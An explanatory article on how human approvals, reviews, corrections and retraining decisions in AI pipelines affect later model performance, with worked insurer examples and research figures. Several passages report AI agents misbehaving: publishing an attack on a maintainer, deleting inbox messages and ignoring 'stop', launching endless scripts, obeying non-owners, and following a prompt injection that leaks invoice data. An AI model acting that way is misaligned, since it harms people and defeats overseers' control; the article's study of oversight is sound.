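# Human actions in AI pipelines and how they affect later model performance

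## What people do in an AI pipeline and how it can change the model

An AI pipeline is the chain of steps, some automatic and some human, that leads from an input to a result. At an insurance company, for instance, software receives a claim, a model decides whether to pay it, and an employee may review the decision before any money goes out. People start pipelines, approve or block steps, check doubtful outputs, fix mistakes, take over control and rate results. Each of these actions can change the outcome of the current case. Whether it also changes how the model performs on later cases depends on what the surrounding software does with the record of the action, and often the software does nothing with it.

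A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. In the simplest form of training, a program gives the model an example that people have already labeled with the right answer, measures how far the model's output is from that label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over thousands or billions of examples. The developers then test the model and put it into use, after which its weights stay fixed. They can later resume training on a smaller, chosen set of data, which is called fine-tuning, and release the result as a new version. This process applies to classifiers that sort X-ray images, language models, software agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in other software), robots and self-driving cars.

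### An insurer's figures

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to decide 10,000 claims a day. The model gives each decision a confidence score, meant to show how likely the decision is to be right, and the claims fall into three bands based on that score.

| Confidence | Claims a day | Share wrong | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| Middle | 1,500 | 12% | 180 |
| Low | 500 | 40% | 200 |
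| All | 10,000 | 5.4% | 540 |

An uncaught error costs €50. A review costs €3, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the claims they review. With no review, errors cost €27,000 a day. If employees review every claim, the insurer pays €30,000 a day for their time. They catch 432 errors and miss 108, which cost another €5,400. Reviewing every claim therefore costs €8,400 a day more than having no review. The high-confidence band contains 30% of the errors, but only one in 50 claims there has an error.

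### Why a model in use does not learn from a correction

Suppose the reviewers catch 432 of the model's roughly 540 errors on Monday. On Tuesday, with a similar mix of claims, the model makes about 540 errors again. Monday's corrections changed 432 rows in a claims database, but they don't affect the model's weights unless someone has built a process that uses the database to update them.

A feedback path is the series of steps by which the record of a human action changes what the system does later. For the insurer, it would work roughly like this. The software saves the reviewer's correction with the model's original answer and the claim as the model received it. Someone decides whether the correction is a reliable label or something else, such as a goodwill payment on a claim that the model rightly refused. The case joins a training set, a training run produces new weights, staff test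 the new version against the old one, and the insurer replaces the old version with the new one. Any of these steps can fail on its own. For example, if the database overwrites the model's answer with the reviewer's, the path breaks at the first step because nobody can tell later that there was an error.

Developers have reasons not to change a model's weights between versions. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job* that an update requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. They say this is prohibitive for many organisations, so an agent becomes no more capable while in use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies lost certification as the main drawback. A released model gathers a benchmark report, a review by testers who try to make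 it misbehave, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply only to the exact weights that were tested. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers update large language models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.

Learning during use is still possible. Online shops and film services promptly use a customer's "like" to update their recommendations. *In-Cell Learning* itself argues that a language model can keep updating its own weights while the released file stays the same, though one of the argument's eight steps remains unresolved.

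### The range of actions and what each leaves behind

A feedback path can only carry what the software recorded. The table gives typical records. Actual systems keep more or less than this.

| Action | Example | Typical record | What the record usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A programmer gives an agent a task | The request, settings, user and time | Whether the result served its purpose |
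| Approve or stop | A manager releases a payment; a user blocks an agent's command | Yes or no, user, time | The reason, and what would have been right |
| Review | A clerk checks a doubtful decision | "Confirmed" or "changed", perhaps a reason code | How closely the clerk looked |
| Correct | A clerk raises a payout from €400 to €900; an editor rewrites a draft | The new value or text, sometimes the old one | Which changes fixed errors and which were taste |
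| Take over | A safety driver grabs the wheel | Sensor data and control movements around the moment | What the machine would have done next |
| Rate | A user clicks "thumbs up" or prefers one of two answers | A score or a preference | The grounds, and the views of everyone who gave no rating |
| Change a rule | A supervisor sends all claims above €5,000 to a person | The new setting and its date | The cases that prompted the change |

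These records differ greatly in how much a model could learn from them. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui, Koppol and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to measure this, using the example of a warehouse robot that restocks shelves. A person can show the robot where an item goes, give its performance a single grade, rank several proposed locations by preference, or evaluate its movement piece by piece and correct it along the way. For each kind of interaction, the paper defines information gain as H(ω) − E[H(ω | c)], where ω is the weights, c is the person's response, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The gain is how much one response should, on average, reduce uncertainty about what the weights ought to be.

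The information in a person's response limits how much uncertainty it can remove. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If a manager approves 98 of every 100 payments, each click carries only about 0.14 bits on average. A free choice among eight proposed actions can carry three bits, and a demonstrated arm movement can carry far more. Responses often provide less information than these limits allow. Cui and colleagues describe a robot that asks its teacher to rank two equally bad grasps. The teacher may struggle to choose and has no way to express how the robot should hold the object.

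### Two classifications of the human role

The usual term for human involvement, "human-in-the-loop", is of little help without a definition. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that it covers both an annotator who labels the examples a learning system is least sure of and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose asking what the process would do without the person. If it could produce no output, the person is in the loop and the role is constitutive, which they compare to a gate. If it would produce outputs by default but the person can prevent or change them, the person is on the loop and the role is corrective, which they compare to a switch.

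The test distinguishes between levels that older scales of automation treat as only a small step apart. On one well-known scale, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between those two levels. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, even when it is routine. Someone who watches and chooses not to intervene leaves the output as it would have been anyway, although the watching may still matter for safety.

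Corrective roles also differ in timing. A synchronous overseer can step in before an output takes effect, while an asynchronous one reads logs or audits afterwards and can change only future behaviour. An anticipatory overseer sets limits before the system acts and revises them based on how it behaves. One car can combine several of these roles. The driver is a gate if the car asks them to confirm each lane change, and a switch if the car picks its own route but the driver may override it. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to act as either, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has anticipatory control.

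Baum and Laux add a separate question, whether the person could have reached the same judgment without the machine. Where the answer is yes they speak of complementary intelligence, and otherwise of hybrid intelligence. Crossing this with the causal roles gives four combinations:

| | Complementary | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A judge weighs a risk score alongside the rest of the case | A surgeon sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay |
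| On the loop | An operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots | A clinician supervises an intensive-care warning system that has reshaped the clinician's own sense of danger |

The clinician's case should worry anyone who collects corrections as training data. If a system has shaped the judgment of the person correcting it, some of its mistakes will look right to that person, and the labels will repeat them. The paper treats this as a problem for oversight, a term it reserves for a corrective role held by someone who is prepared for the job and able to reduce risk substantially. By that definition, an employee who clicks "approve" all day without reading is in the loop but does not provide oversight.

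Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, start from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an algorithm that can pause, hand a question to an outside source and carry on with whatever answer comes back. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if the answer affects which outputs remain possible, and the power to halt the machine does not count. This yields three set-ups:

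- In trivial monitoring the machine asks no real queries. The person can let it finish or stop it. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function that is independent of the person.
- In endpoint action it asks exactly one, at the end, and the answer is the output (a many-one reduction).
- In involved interaction it asks several, with no limit fixed in advance, and computes between them (a Turing reduction).

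Their example is a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, it shows the driver a single route to accept or refuse. For an endpoint action, it offers several routes, perhaps the fastest, the most economical and one with regular fuel stops, and the driver picks one. In an involved interaction, the driver might begin with "I want to visit my sibling". The planner follows up with questions about when, what the driver needs to bring and who else is coming, each depending on earlier answers, and may end by recommending the train or another day. The boundary between the last two can be unclear. Twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance are mathematically close to a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) routes, although no one could read a list that long.

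Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because each question reveals a little of what the machine is doing and gives the person more influence over the result. They concede that it also makes it harder to establish whose contribution caused a failure. They sort failures into five groups: the machine's components, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside circumstances. All five appear in their account of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018, a case they class as trivial monitoring. The employee at the wheel had had nothing to do for 19 minutes and was looking down. The car gave its first warning 0.2 seconds before impact, and the employee took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The employee was formally able to intervene, but a recording of that intervention would contain almost nothing about how a good driver handles the situation.

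The two schemes classify a very common arrangement differently, in which a payment goes out only after a manager clicks "approve" and the manager can otherwise only reject it. Baum and Laux place the manager in the loop because the manager acts as a gate. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring, which they match with human-on-the-loop, because the manager adds nothing to the computation. The causal test seems better for deciding whether anything can happen without the manager. The computational test is more useful for someone who hopes to train a model on the clicks, since a rejection rules out one output without showing what the right one was.

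Both papers describe systems in use and largely leave out learning. Chiodo and colleagues exclude human input during training and development, and Baum and Laux mention retraining only in passing, as something a periodic reviewer might trigger. Neither classification can therefore be used to predict whether an action will improve the model. A payment may require a sign-off that is then archived and never used for training. Marking an email as spam is purely corrective, since the message would otherwise have stayed in the inbox, but Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives it as an everyday example of people helping a classifier learn.

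### Earlier research on people as teachers

The idea of a human in the loop is older than its use in machine learning. Rahwan traces it to supervisory control, the study of operators who occasionally reprogram and monitor a computer that otherwise runs a process alone. He separates two purposes the term has since come to cover, improving a system's accuracy and regulating its behaviour. People regulate a system by catching its errors and by being answerable for them. A credit officer who notices from a photograph that the system has the applicant's age wrong is regulating the system, but catching the error does not improve the scoring model.

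Slow feedback was long a problem in research on improving models. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes a project in which machine-learning specialists grouped protein structures for biochemists. The specialists computed a grouping, met the biochemists to hear what was wrong with it, such as two proteins that did not belong together or a cluster that was too small, and then computed another for the next meeting. Frustrated by the delays, they wrote algorithms that let an expert try many groupings in one sitting. This is interactive machine learning, in which updates to the model are rapid, small and confined to one aspect of its behaviour. Fails and Olsen had introduced the term to human-computer interaction in 2003 with Crayons, a program for separating an object from its background. The user brushed over some pixels of each kind, the program retrained its classifier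 and showed the result, and the user added strokes where the result was wrong. Every correction reached the model within the session because the designers had built the program around this feedback.

Studies of users also showed that they do not behave like the oracles of computing theory. In experiments by Cakmak and others, a robot that kept asking its teacher for labels learned faster, but people found the questions annoying, and some reported that they stopped thinking about what they were teaching. Knox and Stone studied a simulated robot frog that users trained with rewards to reach water. Users gave more praise than criticism, as people generally do in such experiments. This taught an agent that adds up reward over the long term to avoid the water, because reaching it ended the task and stopped the praise.

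Later surveys classify the field in different ways. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) divides it by whether people prepare data, intervene in training, or work within a larger system built around the model. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) divides it by who controls the learning. The system has control in active learning, a human expert has it in machine teaching, and interactive machine learning falls between the two. These surveys concentrate on arrangements designed for learning, but most approvals and corrections at work happen in systems designed to get the work done.

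### Four places where an action can take effect

In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how continual learning has expanded beyond updating a model's weights. A system can now also accumulate what it learns in the software around the model, which they call the harness: its memory, its library of skills and the protocols it follows. They count a change during use as learning only if it outlasts the query that prompted it. For human actions, it helps to include changes that don't last as well, and to separate stored text from rules. Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers changes a refusal to a €900 payment for damage from a burst pipe.

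The effect may stop at the present case. The customer receives the money, and the next customer with a burst pipe receives a refusal.

The software may store the correction as text, such as a note that this policy covers burst pipes, and include it when giving a language model later claims of the same kind. Tablan and colleagues used this method to raise an agent's success rate on simulated banking tasks to 2.6 times its baseline without changing the model's weights.

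A supervisor may respond to errors by adding a rule or a threshold, such as sending every refusal that mentions water damage to a reviewer. The change applies to every claim that meets the condition, starting with the next one. The model still makes the same errors, but fewer of them reach customers. People can easily credit the model with this improvement in the pipeline, although a test of the model alone would show no progress.

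Finally, the correction may enter the weights, usually as one example among thousands in a round of fine-tuning. The model itself can learn to decide burst-pipe cases correctly only at this stage, and perhaps leaking-boiler cases too, which nobody corrected. Fine-tuning can also make the model worse at tasks that no reviewer was checking. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which successive rounds of fine-tuning eroded language models' domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, with greater losses in larger models within the range of one to seven billion weights. Other work they cite found that part of this loss is recoverable, because the model still holds the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task.

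## Starting a process and setting the task

A run can begin when someone types a request and waits for the answer, but many runs begin with nobody watching. Claude Code, a software agent made by Anthropic, allows both. A user can save a task and click "Run now", or schedule it for every weeknight. The task can also start when a colleague proposes a change to the code, or when another program triggers it, such as a monitoring tool that detects a rise in errors. One saved task can have several of these triggers.

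Whatever the trigger, the user sets up the task in advance by writing the goal in a prompt, selecting code repositories, and choosing the network access and outside services, such as Slack, that the agent may use. Anthropic tells users to make the prompt self-contained and to include what success looks like, because the agent works alone. By default, the agent may use every service the user has connected, so a user who skips that setting grants access to all of them. The agent's messages and code changes appear under the user's name. However, the saved prompt doesn't count as approval for anything that comes up during the run.

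The run history marks any session that ended without a reported failure as "Succeeded", even if the agent couldn't do the work. This status is therefore a weak measure of quality, and using it as a training label would teach a model that unfinished work is correct.

People can easily forget to say when a task should end. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents. One researcher asked an agent to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and the agent stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went stale. The agent launched two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. Another request started an exchange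 between two agents that lasted at least nine days. The person making these requests didn't own the agents, so the requests used someone else's computing budget.

### Who answers for a run

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues that responsibility goes back to the person who starts the computation. The argument rests on an imaginary car factory that is fully automated except that a person must press a button to start each car. Once started, the factory can't stop until it finishes the car or fails. In a normal cycle, the person who pressed the button is responsible for the car. In another, a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts. The car works but differs from the design.

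Calderonio concedes that holding the person entirely responsible for the second car may be too much. But the robots didn't decide anything either, since their ability to adapt was part of the program they were running. A program can't begin without an outside start and can't refuse one, so everything it does afterwards carries out that start. The person who presses the button therefore exercises "the last relevant will" behind any harm. Calderonio applies this to a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The commander could have left the weapon switched off, and could foresee that it might make mistakes when operating by itself.

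One objection is that people also respond to outside triggers. Calderonio answers that someone woken by an alarm clock can stay in bed, and that a living thing will act even without a trigger. Another objection is that a programmer could make the machine refuse orders at random, but then the refusal comes from the programmer's will. A third is that starting the process is delegation, which normally moves some responsibility to whoever takes on the task. Calderonio replies that a program, unlike a colleague, can't accept a task, so no responsibility moves to it.

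The argument is harder to sustain for processes that start themselves. By default, OpenClaw starts its agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. A person did switch it on, so Calderonio's premise still holds. But unlike in the factory, where each car requires its own button press, a single press here leads to thousands of runs, and the person who pressed the button may not have had any of them in mind.

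The instructions can also come from someone other than the owner who started the agent. *Form Without Function* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent with the Moltbook add-on fetches a file of instructions from the site's server every 30 minutes and carries them out, so whoever edits that file sets the task. In *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents work on open-ended problems, the agents can change how often their own reminders fire and add new ones, but the developers made two of the reminders impossible to delete.

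In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Python library Matplotlib, after he rejected the agent's code. Its operator had told it to create its own scheduled jobs to find projects and check for mentions of itself, according to The Decoder. The operator would be responsible under Calderonio's argument, but nobody knew who that was, and the operator later came forward only anonymously, as Shambaugh recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Assigning responsibility to whoever starts a run is of little use without a record that connects the run to a person.

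The argument shows that at least one human decision was necessary, but not that this decision deserves most of the blame, because other people's decisions were necessary too. In one case that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent disabled its email at the request of someone who wasn't its owner. They leave open whether the fault lies with that person, the owner, the developers who gave the agent such wide access, or the company that trained the model. For agents that run continuously, there is a better reason to hold the owner responsible than the fact that the owner started the agent. Unlike the factory, such an agent is usually something the owner can pause, so an owner who knows what it is doing and leaves it running is still making a choice.

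### What a request can teach a model

A logged request records what someone asked for and how they worded it. If developers build a training set from these logs, common tasks will fill most of it. For example, after a winter of storms, an insurer's log will contain many requests about burst pipes and few about stolen bicycles. The log doesn't contain the right answers, which have to come from reviewers, users' reactions or another model.

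Search companies receive huge numbers of such requests. *SERM* (2026) describes a model that judges how relevant search results are and keeps training on streams of users' queries. In a live test of a smaller model trained to imitate it, negative feedback fell by 1.2%. Users also rephrased their queries 0.08% less often, which suggests that a few more of them found what they wanted the first time.

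People who have given up on a service send no requests. Suppose a dictation app has 800 users with accent A and 200 with accent B, who all use it equally often. The developers retrain it every month on that month's recordings, all correctly transcribed. The error rate for each accent is 40% minus 0.3 times that accent's percentage share of the recordings, so accent A starts at 40 − 0.3 × 80 = 16%. Each month, each group loses a share of its users equal to its error rate, and 100 new users with accent A and 25 with accent B join.

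| Month | Users, accent A | Users, accent B | Errors, A | Errors, B | Average error in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 16.0% | 34.0% | 19.6% |
| 2 | 772 | 157 | 15.1% | 34.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 756 | 127 | 14.3% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 747 | 107 | 13.8% | 36.3% | 16.6% |
| Long run | 816 | 66 | 12.3% | 37.8% | 14.2% |

The app gets worse for speakers with accent B, even though every transcription in the training set is correct. The developers see the average error fall every month, partly because the people the app serves worst are leaving.

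The example follows a model in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, by Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018). The number of users in a group next month is this month's number times the share who stay, plus newcomers. They show that one group can shrink even if the groups start out equal. In one simulation, two groups of 1,000 began with similar, high accuracy. Chance differences made one slightly smaller, retraining then favored the other, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost vanished from the data. To prevent this, they give extra weight in training to the examples the model handles worst, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group.

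Retraining doesn't always drive a minority away. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a recommender with a majority and a niche group, whose members come back more often when it serves them well. The paper derives a threshold for the majority's share of users, above which the system moves towards losing the niche group. If both groups visit equally often and their average feature vectors have the same length, the threshold is p* = 1/(1 + c), where c is the similarity of the two vectors after rescaling to account for the spread of the data. At c = 0.5, the niche group is at risk once the majority exceeds two thirds of users. At c = 0.9, the threshold is only 53%, because a single model has difficulty distinguishing the groups and ends up fitting the majority's taste. If c is negative, both groups stay.

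Shashidhar and colleagues checked the theory against about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service and found that users with niche tastes left disproportionately often. This fits the theory but doesn't rule out other reasons for leaving. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) found a similar pattern with Meta's chatbot, where users who gave thumbs-down ratings were less likely to still be active in the second week.

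### Starting a retraining run

Retraining also has to start somehow, either because a person decides to do it or because a person has set a rule. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running models in production, lists five triggers: a manual start, a schedule, the arrival of new training data, a measured fall in performance, and a marked change in the inputs. For the insurer, the steps from trigger to release would be these:

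1. **Collect.** The software extracts recent claims with their labels and checks the format. If a field has disappeared, it halts so that staff can investigate.
2. **Train.** It sets some claims aside for testing and trains a new version on the rest.
3. **Test against the old model.** Both versions decide the same test claims. Staff compare the totals and also the results for each region or type of claim, since a better average can hide a worse result for one group.
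4. **Deploy.** The new version first handles a small share of live claims. If it does well it takes over the rest, and staff keep the old version in case they need to return to it.

The cycle can take months, though the company behind the code editor Cursor completes it in about five hours. The segment check in step 3 would have exposed the dictation app's problem if the test set still contained enough people with accent B.

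*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) used 3,933 simulated runs to test whether it makes sense to save money by retraining a model only when its performance falls. In the main set, a simple classifier processed 10,000 examples, and the rule linking inputs to correct answers changed halfway through. Each retraining policy could retrain the classifier at most 5, 10 or 20 times. One policy retrained at fixed intervals, another when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third when a statistical test called ADWIN detected a change in the errors. The table gives average accuracy after the rule changed for models whose weights stayed fixed between retrainings.

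| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Repeated switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The threshold policy often reacted to noise. When retraining was quick, it used an average of 11.7 runs before the change and none after it. ADWIN retrained too little, using only 30% of its allowance under gradual change. The two reactive policies had an advantage only when the rule kept switching back and forth, and that advantage was too small to be statistically reliable. Schedules can also fail. If training and release take 520 steps and the schedule calls for a run every 500, the system skips every other run.

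These results favor a schedule as the default for a model like the insurer's, even though the simulation helped the reactive policies by supplying the right answer immediately after each prediction. An insurer may learn of a wrong refusal only when the customer appeals months later, and Dasari expects such delays to hurt reactive policies further. However, Dasari didn't test a mixed policy that keeps a schedule and adds extra runs after a clear decline.

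Retraining also has to save more than it costs. Suppose a run costs the insurer €60,000, including staff time, and lowers the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. With no reviewers, that prevents 20 errors a day and saves €1,000, so the run pays for itself after 60 days. If the claims change again after a month, the insurer loses money.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general rule. Over T periods, the best number of retraining runs is at most T − √(α/L), where α is the cost of one run divided by the cost of getting every decision in one period wrong, and L is the most that the error rate can differ between models trained on successive periods' data. For the insurer, a month of wrong decisions would cost €15 million, so α is 0.004. If L is 0.003 percentage points, the limit over 12 months is 12 − √(0.004/0.00003), or about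 0.45. That is less than one, so the insurer shouldn't retrain that year.

Regol and colleagues also tested a method that forecasts the accuracy of current and future models and retrains when the forecast justifies the cost. It had the lowest combined cost of errors and retraining on six of seven datasets. On the electricity price data, a planner with perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times on average when the retraining cost was low and never when it was high. The ADWIN detectors retrained about once in both cases because their rule for retraining does not include cost.

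Neither study tested people making the decision. A manager can know about a change before it causes any errors, such as new policy terms that take effect in January. But manual decisions tend to be infrequent. Google Cloud says teams with a fully manual process release a new version only a couple of times a year, and often don't monitor how the current one performs.

Retraining sometimes has no benefit or does slight harm. When Dasari let the model adjust its weights after every example, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. On a set of real loans, never retraining scored 71.5% and retraining on a schedule scored 70.2%, because each full retraining used a small batch of recent cases and the model briefly lost what it had learned from older ones. The model was a simple linear one, so the result may not carry over to large neural networks.

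A better model can also be worse for some of its users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studied the Keep4o movement, whose members objected when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o. Users had developed ways of working with GPT-4o, and a replacement with similar functions wasn't immediately as valuable to them. The insurer's reviewers could have the same trouble if a new version makes fewer errors but makes them on different kinds of claims, where the reviewers haven't yet learned to look.

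## Approving, blocking or stopping an action

Suppose the insurer lets an agent settle small claims but requires an employee's approval for each payment. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes how such an approval works:

1. The model proposes an action by writing a structured request, such as a payment of €900 to a certain account. Nothing has happened yet.
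2. The software around the model checks the request against a policy, which may cover every payment or only those above a set amount.
3. If the policy calls for approval, the software saves the state of the run and pauses it.
4. An employee sees the name of the tool and the details the model filled in, then approves the request, edits it, or rejects it with or without a comment.
5. The run resumes. An approved payment goes out. After a rejection, the model receives a message about the refusal and tries something else or gives up.

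The toolkit has a separate option for answering the agent's questions. LangChain warns developers not to use it to refuse an action, because the model treats the answer as the result of a successful action. If an employee typed "don't pay this" there, the payment would appear in the log to have worked. The agent's software may also change during a long wait for a reply, so OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to a similar toolkit, advises developers to store a version marker with the paused run.

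### Approvals, vetoes and emergency stops

If a payment needs an employee's approval and the employee does nothing, the payment isn't made. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* describes approvals that can wait for months or years, as well as a kind that expires after a set time. With a time-limited veto, the software instead announces the payment and makes it ten minutes later unless someone objects. Claims can then be paid while the employee is at lunch, but the log doesn't show whether the employee read the claim and agreed or never saw it.

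An emergency stop halts a run in progress. Someone has to notice the problem first, and the stop doesn't undo anything. If the agent has already made 40 of 100 wrong payments, stopping it prevents only the other 60.

People also need a way to stop an agent that works without its cooperation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. The model has to interpret a typed "stop" like any other text, but ending the program or cancelling its access to the inbox works whatever the model does. Anything the agent has started separately, such as the endless background scripts in the OpenClaw experiment, has to be stopped separately.

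Experienced users rely less on approvals and more on interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of the agent's work steps.

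### How often people catch a dangerous action

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Most permission prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews.

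Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model judges actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

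Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they weren't working on their own code, so a wrong click couldn't damage anything of theirs.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison wasn't randomized, and people may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

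Two independent experiments also found that people approve many harmful actions, though the participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 proposed actions, half of them unsafe. Some saw an ordinary prompt with a short description, while others also saw the user's original instructions, the relevant history and a statement of the action's overall effect in a fuller display. Yan had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

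| Experiment | Harmful actions among those judged | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | One planted in each session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller display | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

Fatigue can't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic's testers blocked only 17% even early on. A more likely reason is that participants in the other two experiments had only to judge actions, and bad actions came up constantly. Prompts interrupted the testers' coding and were nearly always harmless, as they are for a working programmer. The low figure may therefore be closer to everyday use, although programmers with their own files at stake could be more careful. The actions in Yan's study were also milder and more open to debate. Of the 34 people who had to approve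 every action, 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 allowed a public post saying the user was travelling.

Programmers' own accounts support the idea that attention fades. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks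 routine, but it runs whatever code is in the script.

The automated check's 89% also needs qualifying, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent proposed deleting a colleague's. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of such actions. Claude Code's did best, but it approved 13 of 24 and blocked 37% of the legitimate actions. The main problem was missing information, since in 132 of 143 cases the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. After Yang and colleagues added the rules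 to the requests, Claude Code's checker approved 8% of the same 24 actions, compared with 67% in a repeat test without the rules.

### What an approval tells a learner

A developer might want to use approvals as evidence that an action was safe. Suppose 1% of proposed actions are dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved action is dangerous is

0.01 × d / (0.01 × d + 0.99 × s),

where d is the share of dangerous actions that people approve and s is the share of safe actions that they approve. With Anthropic's figures, d is 86.4% and s is about 97%, so an approval lowers the chance of danger from 1% to 0.89%. The two rates come from different settings, however. The 97% covers all prompts that users saw in their own work, and the 86.4% comes from the paid testers. Hossain and colleagues measured both rates on the same people, which allows a cleaner calculation.

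| Source of the rates | Safe actions approved | Dangerous actions approved | Chance of danger after approval | Chance of danger after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 97% | 86.4% | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 0.60% | 5.2% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller display | 85.8% | 24.2% | 0.28% | 5.1% |

With Anthropic's rates, a click provides on average about 0.0015 bits of information about whether the action was dangerous, compared with about 0.08 bits for knowing for certain. The fuller display makes approvals much more informative but hardly changes how informative refusals are. Safe actions are so common that about 95% of refused actions are safe in all three rows. People may have refused them for good reasons, such as not wanting the action yet, but a training set that labels every refused action "dangerous" would mislabel most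 of them.

An approval covers only what the approval prompt showed. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a careful person might approve. A model trained on that approval would learn that sending the file was right.

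### What a refusal or a stop leaves open

If an agent has eight equally likely options for handling a claim and only one is right, an employee's refusal without a reason rules out one option and provides 0.19 bits of information. If the employee adds "this customer's account is under investigation, so don't send money to it", that might rule out six of the eight and provide 2 bits. The reason can also apply to later claims from the same customer, whereas a refusal without one might have been only about the amount.

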